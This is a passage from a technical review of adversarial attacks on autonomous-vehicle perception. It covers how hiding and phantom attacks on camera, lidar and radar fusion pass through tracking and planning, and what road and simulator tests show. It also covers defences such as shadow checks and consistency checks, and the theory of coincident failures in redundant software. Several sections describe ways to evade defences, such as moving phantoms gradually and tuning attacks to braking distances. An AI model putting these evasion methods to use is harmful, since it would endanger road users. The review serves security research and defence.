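In feature-level fusion, whether attacking one sensor is enough depends on the trained model and on how far the attacker can push each sensor's features. One sensor was often enough in the digital tests, but usually for attackers who knew the model. A joint attack can be worthwhile when attacking one sensor succeeds only some of the time, as with EPNet. But against MMF on XENITH, optimising the object against the lidar as well as the camera hid only another 0.3% of the vehicles.

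## From a fooled detector to a crash: how far the experiments carry to real vehicles

A detector processes one frame at a time (one camera image or one lidar scan), but a car rarely brakes because of a single frame. Usually, tracking software links detections of the same object across frames, prediction software estimates where each tracked object will go, and a planner chooses a path and speed. Any of these stages may remove a brief detection error or make it worse.

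Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to trace how a sensor error could travel through these stages and cause physical harm. Of the 59 attacks they examined on object detection or the vehicle's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The review relies mostly on expert judgement about each attack's path, with a few small experiments.

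### What has to go wrong after detection

A hiding attack has to last, because tracking software allows for occasional missed detections by keeping an object in its records for several frames after it was last detected. The misses also have to happen while the car still has room to stop.

A phantom must also last and seem close enough to require a response. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to spoof an object within 5 m of a modern lidar, because nearby objects produce dense, detailed point clouds. An attacker may be able to place a false vehicle farther away and move it towards the car's path, as Hallyburton and colleagues did in their simulated intersection. The prediction software extrapolates that movement, and the planner brakes for the expected collision.

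Prediction software doesn't always amplify errors in this way. Researchers have attacked a type of neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise Apollo mostly assumes that vehicles follow their lanes, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that works on a chain of research models may therefore have no effect on Apollo.

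Tracking can also turn a mild error into a serious one. Zhang and colleagues took recorded driving data and switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker discarded the car and its history, and the replacement track was too short for the predictor to use, even though the detector had found the vehicle throughout. The researchers inserted the wrong labels themselves, so the experiment shows a weakness in the later stages but does not show that an attacker could exploit it on a road.

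Automatic emergency braking often relies on radar. In cars where it works separately from the main driving software, it might react to an object that the camera and lidar have both missed. The simulated crashes with misshapen cones and layered boards involved only Apollo's driving software, so they don't show whether such a backup would have helped.

### Counting the frames

How long an attack has to last depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracking rules. Some tests in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used Apollo's settings, under which the tracker starts following an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after missing it in six.

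Suppose a car travels at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), processes 20 frames a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It moves 0.78 m between frames, and its braking distance is

*v*²/2*a* = 15.6²/(2 × 6) ≈ 20.4 m

not counting any delay before the brakes act. Suppose also that the detector would normally start to find the object at 40 m. The car then processes about 25 frames, in 1.25 seconds, before it reaches the last point at which it can stop. To keep the object hidden, the attacker must prevent any run of four detections in those 25 frames.

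If the car is already tracking the object, however, the attacker needs the car to miss it in six consecutive frames, during which the car travels 4.7 m. For example, if the car last detects the object at 25 m, the attack must succeed in all of the next six frames.

The table shows the attacker's chances if each frame fails independently of the others.

| Share of frames in which the car misses the object | Chance that the car starts tracking it between 40 and 20 m | Chance that the car loses an existing track between 25 and 20 m |
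|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 70% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 57% | 2% |

Preventing a track is therefore much easier than erasing one. An attack that hides an object in 90% of frames almost always succeeds if the car has never tracked the object, but only about half the time if it has to erase an existing track in the last six frames.

If the system counts an object as detected when either of two sensors finds it, a frame fails only when both detectors miss the object. If each misses it in 90% of frames, and the misses are unrelated, both miss it in 81%. The chance that both miss it in six frames in a row is then 0.81⁶, or 28%.

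The middle column also applies to phantoms, which become more dangerous once the car starts tracking them. The car has a 57% chance of starting to track a phantom that it detects in half of the 25 frames.

Successive views of an object look much alike, so real frames aren't independent, and misses and detections both tend to come in runs. We therefore can't tell from an attack's average success rate whether a car would stop. We need to know where in the approach the misses occurred and how long they lasted.

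### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which covered only cameras, tested whether published attacks would change how a car drives. The team printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks and filmed them along a driver's approach, starting 45 m away. They ran four image detectors on the videos, in five pairings of attack and detector, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach.

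They then used those rates in a driving simulator. For example, if an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the sign's detections at that distance. The rest of the driving system consisted of a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard control software.

The attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average and 71% at best. Yet the simulated car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the attacks worked mainly when the sign was far away. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Under one attack on YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 20 and 15 m away, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

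The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. The attack targeted YOLO v2, an older detector that never found even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 m away, and the average included misses beyond that distance as successes for the attack. Between 15 and 10 m, where detection mattered for a vehicle travelling at 25 mph, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

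Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the car's motion in mind. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a car at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has width *s* is proportional to

1/*s*²

The sign therefore appears small in the camera image far more often than large. Earlier attackers optimised their patterns for all sizes equally, which gave too much weight to views from a few metres away, when the car could no longer stop. The new method followed the 1/*s*² distribution and concentrated on distances at which the car could still stop.

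With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 72% of trials, averaged over six combinations of attack and speed that had never succeeded before the changes. The rate was 20% with only the first change and 28% with only the second. Results ranged from 10% for one attack at 25 mph to 100% for the same type of attack at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign is easier to hide.

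The original zeros do not show that published attacks are harmless. With braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, a car at 35 mph needs 36 m to stop. Under those conditions, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The team also tested an existing patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, which caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average. Redesigning the shirt with the new method raised that to 82%.

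The simulator deleted each detection independently of the others, so it probably produced fewer long runs of misses than a real camera would. The figures may therefore understate how often an attack could make the tracker lose an object.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) moved from simulation to commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from top-selling US brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. This study also covers only cameras, and the researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not by whether it braked.

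The team couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed patterns to fool two public detectors and relied on those patterns also working on the cars. They tested three published attacks with both detectors and every sign type that each car could recognise. This gave 30 combinations, and they ran each three times. Twenty-eight had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in every run.

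The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 52% for transfer between research models. Extrapolating from the research models would have overestimated the danger to most of these cars and underestimated it for one. One of the two successful attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that point. An ordinary tracker typically drops an undetected object within about three seconds.

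With this kind of memory, a phantom sign has to work only once, but a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. When the team rescored earlier hiding attacks on that basis, some reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even in the white-box setting.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks' poor transfer to software they weren't designed for seems to explain at least as much.

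The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m from the sign. This gave the camera 22 seconds to recognise the sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car from five brands, but they tested only four models, each from a different brand.

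These results provide little evidence about how well a car would resist a misshapen cone or a hidden vehicle. The software can safely remember where a stop sign is because the sign stays in one place, but it has to keep updating the position of a pedestrian or a moving car. A map can also show where to expect a stop sign, but not where someone has just left a cone.

### How researchers tested the joint attacks

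No study of a joint attack has included a test like the one on commercial cars. The table compares the main joint attacks so far, along with the frustum attack, which spoofs only the lidar.

| Study | Sensors fooled | Type of test | Attacker's knowledge | Target software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Camera, lidar | Digital; miniature; full-size for lidar only; driving simulator | White-box | Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, YOLO v3 |
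| Tu and colleagues, 2021 | Camera, lidar | Digital | White-box | MMF |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2021 | Camera, lidar | Digital | Object designed for each target | Frustum PointNet, EPNet |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021 | Lidar, in line with the camera | Digital; driving simulator; full-size with a stationary lidar | Black-box | Apollo and four research fusion models |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | Camera, lidar, radar | Digital; full-size; detections replayed in Apollo's planner | White-box | YOLO v3, PointPillars and six learned fusion models |
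| Cui and colleagues, 2026 | Camera, lidar | Digital | Object designed for each target | BEVFusion, DeepInteraction |
| Khan and Hasan, 2026 | Camera and lidar intended | Digital | Approximate sensor positions | PointPillars |

Only Zhu and colleagues fooled all the sensors of a moving, full-size car at once. They drove at no more than 20 mph. At that speed, the braking distance in the earlier example falls from 20 m to under 7 m, so the car has more time to detect an object before it must brake, and the attacker has to keep the object hidden until the car is much closer.

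The software in the table is often older than the study that tested it. Zhu and colleagues used PointPillars, a lidar detector from 2019, and a 2017 lidar model. The newest targets, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, have been tested against joint attacks only in recorded data. Nobody has published a test of a joint attack on a current commercial system, so we don't know how much better one would do.

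Evidence is also short across research on perception attacks. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 15 included any real-world testing, and fewer covered varied weather or lighting. Their summary table lists seven studies of fusion, but only three attacked camera and lidar together, one each by Cao, Tu and Zhu and their colleagues. Of the other four, two concern how a vehicle estimates its own position, and two tamper with only one sensor.

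Khan and colleagues also criticise the field for short-term evaluation. Their main objection is that every study tested for an immediate error, such as a missed sign, and none examined an attack that slowly degrades a sensor, for example by corrupting a lidar's calibration over months.

They blame practical obstacles for much of this. A joint attack needs expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and a realistic test needs a closed track and an expensive vehicle. Academic researchers also rarely have access to commercial fusion software. Simulators are a poor substitute because most don't model how a false signal interacts with a real sensor.

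Khan and colleagues' digital test of their proposed phantom for camera and lidar did not include two problems that a physical projection would face. They note that automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible projection would need far more power to show up in the image. But too much power would saturate the camera and might make the false object less convincing.

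### Robotaxis and incidents on public roads

A current robotaxi differs from the test cars in both its software and its number of sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has several sensors of each kind, whereas Zhu and colleagues attacked one of each. Several cameras may view an object from slightly different positions, and a board or cone designed for one viewpoint might fail from another. But a cone that works from every angle would also fool extra cameras that run the same detector. We also can't tell from sensor counts how many sensors cover the same spot, or what the car does when they disagree.

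Some newer driving systems may also lack the separate stages described above. Zhang and colleagues left out these end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a network may still use information from earlier frames, but it needn't have a rule that creates a track after four detections or deletes it after six, so those frame counts might not apply.

It is unclear whether anyone has attempted a joint attack on a public road. The searches behind the two reviews were for research papers (from 2019 to 2025 in one and 2015 to 2025 in the other), not incident reports from operators or regulators. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, between July 2021 and May 2024, but they don't attribute any of them to an attack.

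Crash records might not reveal an attack. If both detectors missed a cone, the car's logs could look the same whether someone had designed the cone to fool the detectors or they had failed to detect an ordinary one. To tell which, investigators would have to recover the cone and test it against the same software.

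## Defences that add a condition the attacker must also meet

To hide a cone from an unprotected camera-lidar system, an attacker needs a shape that lowers two confidence scores. A defence can add a third condition, such as leaving no gap in the lidar points behind the cone. Whether this helps depends on how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once.

The best way to test a defence is to run an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Many defences have been tested only against attacks that existed before them, so their published results may be too favourable.

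### Filtered inputs and retrained detectors

A simple defence is to alter the sensor data before they reach the detectors. Median smoothing, for example, replaces each value with the median of the values around it, which removes small irregularities. The cone then has to fool the detectors despite the smoothing.

Cao and colleagues tested four filters against their misshapen cone, using the newest Apollo detectors: median smoothing, JPEG compression, storing each value less precisely, and a network trained to reconstruct clean inputs. Median smoothing worked best, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the system miss ordinary cones. Heavier filtering eventually degraded the data so much that both detectors missed ordinary cones too.

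The team did not test the filters against an adaptive attack, but noted that other researchers had already used adaptive attacks to bypass all four methods. In principle, the attacker only has to include the filter in the simulation and repeat the search. If the filter blocks the gradient, a smooth approximation may restore it, as it did for the grid cells in the original attack.

Cao and colleagues retrained the camera detector YOLO v3 with misshapen benches added to its training data. They did not retrain Apollo's lidar detector because its training data aren't public. The attack's success rate against the pair fell from 100% to 69%. Because an attack had to fool both detectors, improving just the camera detector stopped nearly a third of the attacks.

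They also tried adversarial training, but the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. To save computing time, they ran only two search steps for each new object. That was probably too few to produce objects the detector could learn from, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Tu and colleagues had much better results with it against their roof object.

Retraining can also make a detector worse at finding real objects. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, added spoofed cars to the training data of two lidar detectors. Spoofing success fell only from 84% to 70% against PointPillars and from 88% to 80% against PointRCNN, while precision on the real cars that are hardest to detect dropped by over 10%. A partly hidden real car returns few laser points, much like a spoofed one, so training a detector to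 reject spoofed cars may also make it miss real ones.

Zhu and colleagues designed a retraining method to defend against their own layered boards. They looked for positions around 6,851 vehicles where an added object most affected detection, then penalised the system during training for being sensitive to those positions. Retraining reduced how often the boards hid the car from 94% of cases to 50%, and the system still found every car when there was no attack. An adaptive attacker would search for positions the training had not covered. The paper doesn't report whether the team repeated its search on the retrained system.

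Researchers have tested some newer defences more realistically. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested theirs on a real lidar as well as in simulation in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, and published a follow-up, *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested PhySense, a camera defence, in real driving and report that it resists adaptive attacks. Both teams designed their defences for attacks on one sensor, but such a defence could still stop a joint hiding attack if the vehicle accepts a detection from either sensor.

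### Checking the path of the laser pulses

CARLO, which Sun and colleagues developed, rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. It measures this in two ways. The quicker one is

*g* = points behind the box / all points in the box's frustum

where the frustum starts at the lidar instead of the camera. If 70 of 100 points lie behind the box, *g* is 0.7, far too high for a solid car. Points from the ground can blur the result, so in unclear cases CARLO also divides the box into small cells and calculates the share that pulses have crossed. This second measure separates real cars from false ones more clearly, but takes about 100 milliseconds per car, compared with 5 for the first. Using it only when necessary brings the average down to 8.5 milliseconds.

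In tests with false cars 5 to 8 m ahead, CARLO cut the average success rate of spoofing to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away.

Sun and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. They tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the false points, so that the box would contain less empty space, but couldn't shrink it enough. The frustum attack later got past CARLO by placing false points behind a real car, so resisting one adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence will resist another.

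*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a check on the region behind an object, where the lidar should record almost nothing. For an object of height *h* at distance *d*, and a lidar mounted at height *H*, this shadow has length

*l* = *dh*/(*H* − *h*)

A 1 m cone 7 m from a lidar mounted at 1.8 m should cast a shadow 8.75 m long. Shadow-Catcher adds up the points it finds there, giving more weight to those near the object or the middle of the shadow, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. It examines only a thin layer near the ground, because branches and signs can produce points higher up.

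The defence detected 94% of phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects, usually because a larger object stood behind them. These figures come from tests with phantoms placed 5 to 8 m ahead in recorded scenes. It did far worse in tests by Hallyburton and colleagues.

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both start from a detected object, so neither can find an object that the detectors have missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes software that instead searches the road ahead for gaps in the lidar points, then looks between each gap and the lidar for whatever caused it. If it finds a group of points there that belongs to no detected object, it reports an unidentified obstacle.

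Checking for the shadow an object casts in the lidar data comes closest to a defence against the misshapen cone. A few centimetres of dents can fool a neural network, but the cone still blocks laser pulses and so casts a shadow. The attacker would need an object that the detectors miss and that also casts no recognisable shadow.

Hau and colleagues ran the check on 7,480 KITTI scenes and matched shadows to 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in the search area. The missed objects were near the edge of that area, so their shadows fell outside it. Estimated distances to objects were wrong by 1.8 m on average, which could matter for a car that is about to brake.

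The researchers simulated the hiding attacks by deleting the objects' labels. The test therefore shows that ordinary objects cast detectable shadows, but the researchers assumed that an attack would leave the shadow intact. The labelled objects in KITTI are mostly cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A traffic cone casts a much narrower shadow, perhaps little wider than one of the method's 30 cm cells.

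The prototype was also far too slow, taking 36.5 seconds per scene. A car at 30 km/h would travel about 300 m in that time.

A spoofer could place false points in the shadow, or could remove the object's own points so that the software finds nothing to explain the shadow. *You Can't See Me* describes a spoofing attack that removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate in tests with a moving vehicle. It also reports that the attack worked on two popular defences against spoofing and object hiding.

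### Plausible motion and matching distances

Real cars usually come into view gradually, so an object that appears suddenly is suspicious. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses this idea and reports detecting more than 98% of spoofed cars on average. *ADoPT* (2023) compares the lidar points themselves from one frame to the next. It detects more than 85% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 10%, but as published it is designed only for false objects injected in a single frame.

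An attacker can pass a motion check by moving the phantom gradually, as Hallyburton and colleagues did. Their tracker rejected any detection too far from the position it predicted. For movement along one line, a standard version with a 99% threshold accepts a detection if

*z*²/*q* ≤ 6.63

where *z* is the distance between the detection and the prediction, and *q* is the variance expected from ordinary errors. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the tracker accepts a discrepancy of up to 1.3 m. Each accepted detection then shifts the next prediction, so a series of small errors can carry the track a long way.

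A lower limit would leave the attacker less room but would also reject more correct measurements. Even the 99% threshold rejects one correct measurement in 100, or one every 20 seconds for each tracked object at the five updates a second that Hallyburton and colleagues used.

Comparing distances could help against the frustum attack, which falsifies only the lidar distance. Two cameras side by side can measure distance from the difference between their views. For cameras a distance *B* apart with a focal length of *f* pixels, an error of one pixel in matching the views changes the estimated distance *Z* by about

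*Z*²/(*fB*)

If *f* is 1,000 and the cameras are 0.5 m apart, the error is 0.2 m for an object 10 m away but 1.8 m at 30 m. The cameras could therefore reveal a false distance more easily near the car than farther away.

LIFE uses paired cameras but checks distance at only a few points. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that false points behind a real car would fall where LIFE makes no comparison. Khan and colleagues name the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps.

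An attacker can also interfere with networks that estimate distance from a single camera image. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) does this with a lens near the vehicle's camera, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses scratches that leave streaks in the image. According to the lens study, lidar or radar can defeat its attack, depending on how the fusion system uses the camera's estimate. To pass a comparison with lidar, the attacker would have to shift the camera and lidar distances by matching amounts.

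Comparing distances would not expose the misshapen cone, however accurate the cameras are. Both sensors measure the cone's position correctly, but the detectors fail to recognise it.

These defences are hard to compare because each team tested against its own attacks. *ATLAS* (2026) offers a common test of lidar detectors, including some that use several frames or add a camera. It adds and removes points in recordings from Waymo vehicles, within limits based on emerging spoofing hardware. Its attacks are black-box, so a good score wouldn't show that a system could resist an attacker who knew its defences.

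### More sensors, and how much each one counts

Cao and colleagues suggested two defences but tested neither. The first was to add cameras and lidars at different positions on the vehicle, so that the same object would have to fool detectors from several angles. The second was to add radar, though they warned that it couldn't solve the problem completely because an object's shape affects radar too.

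An extra sensor makes an attack harder only if the fusion system's output depends on it. Zhu and colleagues developed a way to measure this dependence with their layered boards. They change only the boards' colours to affect the camera, only their tilt to affect the radar, and only their position to affect the lidar. For each sensor, they record the largest change in the fusion system's final confidence in each scene, then normalise the three values and average them over all scenes.

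The table shows the results for seven systems. A dash means that the system doesn't use that sensor.

| System | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | Feature-level | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
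| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

WBFusion relied about equally on all its sensors, while each of the others depended mainly on one. RRPN depended most heavily on a single sensor, as one might expect from a cascade in which radar determines where the camera data are examined. A joint attack on all three of WBFusion's sensors can still succeed, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that WBFusion is the most robust of the seven because attacking only some of its sensors may not change the result.

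The scores are less precise than they look. In the same paper, moving a board changed the camera and radar detectors' confidence at least as much as the lidar detector's, so some of the effect attributed to lidar may come from the other sensors.

A sensor with a low score can still be vulnerable. The camera scores only 0.19 for BEVFusion, yet Cheng and colleagues severely degraded the same model with a printed patch that affected only the camera. The method measures how a system responds to these boards, and another attack may exploit a sensor that the boards hardly affect. The method is most useful for finding systems in which a supposed backup has almost no influence.

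### Maps and other vehicles

Hallyburton and colleagues note that a tracker can also use a map to flag objects that are where they shouldn't be, such as a car driving through a building. The attacker then has to keep the phantom on a plausible path, which is easy if it only needs to appear in the next lane.

Other vehicles can provide a second view of the same place. Guesmi and Shafique describe a defence called FDII, in which nearby vehicles share lidar scans and look for discrepancies. A laser aimed at one vehicle wouldn't affect the others' scans, and a cone hidden from one angle may be visible from another.

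But the sender of shared data may be lying, so several defences compare what the vehicles report and place less trust in a vehicle that disagrees with the rest. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of defence to reduce trust in an honest vehicle.

The TrustFlip attack uses an object that lidar detectors miss from one direction but find from others. The chosen vehicle truthfully reports that it detects nothing, while the vehicles around it report an obstacle. The defence therefore classes the chosen vehicle as unreliable and discounts or excludes its data. The other vehicles lose its view of places they can't see themselves. The attacker never has to break into a vehicle or send a false message, though designing the object requires white-box knowledge of the detector and the defence.

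Liu and colleagues tested TrustFlip against four defences on two datasets. In the worst case, the defence flagged or suppressed the honest vehicle in 88% of scenarios, and the group's average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points. The team also scanned full-size prototypes and printed miniatures with real lidars and confirmed that the objects looked different from different directions. These scans did not test the attack on a working network of vehicles.

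The paper that proposes TrustReflect describes a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. A defence must react to small disagreements to catch a vehicle that sends subtly false data, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to make the defence distrust an honest vehicle. With TrustReflect, each vehicle marks the areas where its own perception is uncertain, and the defence ignores those areas when judging trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the case. A dishonest vehicle might try to abuse the rule by marking the area it falsified as uncertain.

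### What the car should do after an alarm

Detecting an attack is easier than working out which sensor is right, because a disagreement alone doesn't show whether someone has hidden a real cone or faked one.

Some checks do provide evidence about which source is wrong. Shadow-Catcher includes a classifier that distinguishes phantoms from real objects whose shadows an attacker has filled with false points, so that the car doesn't dismiss a real object as fake. It relies on the false points behind a real object being sparser than the points behind a phantom, and it withstood a simulated attacker who could place fewer than 200 points. That was a reasonable limit in 2020, but Sato and colleagues have since injected more than 6,000 points into one older lidar.

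The car could instead brake whenever its sensors disagree or the lidar records something in the lane that no detector can identify. Braking for unidentified objects might well have stopped it from hitting the misshapen cone, but harmless things also trigger such alarms. The shadow search by Hau and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 11.9%, mainly from road dividers and traffic lights. The lidar correctly detected these objects, but a car that braked for each of them would be unusable. It would also have to work out whether the object was in its path.

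False alarms matter even more because attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 100,000 objects a car detects is a phantom, and the car uses a check with Shadow-Catcher's published rates. Among 100,000 objects, the check would catch the phantom 94% of the time and wrongly flag about 6,900 real objects, or roughly 7,300 false alarms for every phantom caught. CARLO's 99.5% precision would also be lower on ordinary roads, because it was measured in scenes to which the researchers had added false cars. Without them, real cars would make up a much larger share of the objects it rejected.

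Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove some of these errors, but not all. If Shadow-Catcher flags a parked car because a lorry stands behind it, it will probably do so again in the next frame. Waiting also uses up distance that the approaching vehicle may need for braking.

Needless braking is dangerous. Cao and colleagues point out that even a successful emergency stop can lead to a crash if the vehicle behind doesn't stop in time. Braking whenever the camera and lidar disagree also amounts to the "either" rule, which makes phantom attacks easier.

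Slowing down is a milder response that gives the car more time to collect data. This could help if the attack works only from certain distances or angles. In the simulated crash with the misshapen cone, both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so slowing down could have helped only if the car also had a check that didn't depend on recognising the object.

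## Why safeguards that rarely fail together by chance can still be defeated together

A developer who adds a second safeguard can test how often both fail on the same input. If that almost never happens, the pair is probably much safer against accidents than either safeguard alone. But the test is weak evidence of safety against attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs on which both fail.

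### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose one safeguard fails on a share *p*₁ of ordinary inputs and another on a share *p*₂. Both fail on a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if less often. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives this formula for two computer programs. The BMW calculation multiplied the failure rates of camera, lidar and radar, and so assumed that the failures were independent.

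Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs. Each safeguard fails on 100 of them, and both fail on 10. A random input therefore defeats both safeguards 1% of the time, which is the rate expected if the failures were independent (0.1 × 0.1), so their covariance is zero. But an attacker who can find and use any of those 10 inputs succeeds every time.

The table keeps each safeguard's failure rate at 10% and changes only the overlap.

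| Inputs on which both fail | Covariance | Joint failure on random inputs | Attacker who can find and use any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 5% | Succeeds |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | Succeeds |
| 1 | −0.009 | 0.1% | Succeeds |
| 0 | −0.01 | 0% | Fails |

Reducing the overlap from 50 inputs to one makes accidents 50 times rarer but doesn't stop this attacker. Only an empty overlap does.

Real attackers may not know which inputs defeat both safeguards, or may be unable to produce them. For an attacker who tries inputs at random, adding the second safeguard raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100. How much it slows a better-informed attacker depends on how well that attacker can search.

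The dented traffic cones show how much a good search can matter. The camera and lidar detectors both missed the randomly dented cones in 8% of scenes and the optimised cones in 100%. The 8% estimates how often one method of random denting produces a shape that fools both detectors. The 100% means that the search found such a shape within the attacker's limits in every scene. A lower figure for random dents would have suggested that accidental damage was less likely to fool both detectors, but the optimised shapes that fool them could still have existed.

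### Programs written separately to the same specification

Software engineers have argued for decades about a similar problem in N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and usually takes the majority answer. Copies of one program share all its bugs, but engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If the programs failed independently, two that each failed once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses.

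Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. They imagined all the programs that teams might write and defined a function *θ*(*x*), the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. Later authors call this the input's difficulty. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over ordinary inputs, this is

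E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both do so with probability

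0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

instead of 0.25. The coins don't affect each other, but they share the same conditions.

The difference can be much larger for software. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers wanted a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would have been enough if they failed independently, but because some inputs were harder than others, the designers needed 17. Adding programs can even make a majority vote less reliable if more than half of the possible programs fail on some inputs.

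### From average difficulty to the hardest input

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the theory with five inputs and four possible programs, called P, Q, R and S here. A team writes P with probability 10%, Q with 20%, R with 40% and S with 30%.

| Input | Share of ordinary use | Programs that fail | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | P | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | Q, R | 0.6 |
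| 4 | 0.45% | P, Q, R | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | S | 0.3 |

On average, one program fails on 0.58% of ordinary inputs, and two programs from separate teams fail together on 0.37%. That is about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

The example is about accidents, but it can also include an attacker who chooses the input. How often each input occurs in ordinary use then no longer matters. An attacker who doesn't know which two programs the system runs would choose input 4, which defeats both with probability 0.7² = 49%. The risk from this attacker depends on the highest value of *θ*², rather than on the average, as it does for accidents.

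An attacker who knows which programs are running can succeed more often. If neither program is S, which happens 49% of the time, both fail on input 4. If both are S, which happens 9% of the time, both fail on input 5. The attacker can therefore defeat 58% of pairs. In the other 42%, one program is S and the other isn't, so no input defeats both.

Making such well-matched pairs more likely would help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance in the formula is replaced by the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative.

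Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written with one method fail on 2% of the first kind and never on the second, while programs written with another method fail on 2% of the second kind and never on the first. Each program fails on 1% of inputs overall, but two programs written with different methods never fail together. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on one in 10,000 inputs.

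Littlewood and colleagues warn that developers can't assume a negative covariance in a real project, because they rarely know which inputs each method handles badly. The theoretical case for using different methods is also clearest when only one program needs to work. With a majority vote among three programs, using different methods can make the system less reliable.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

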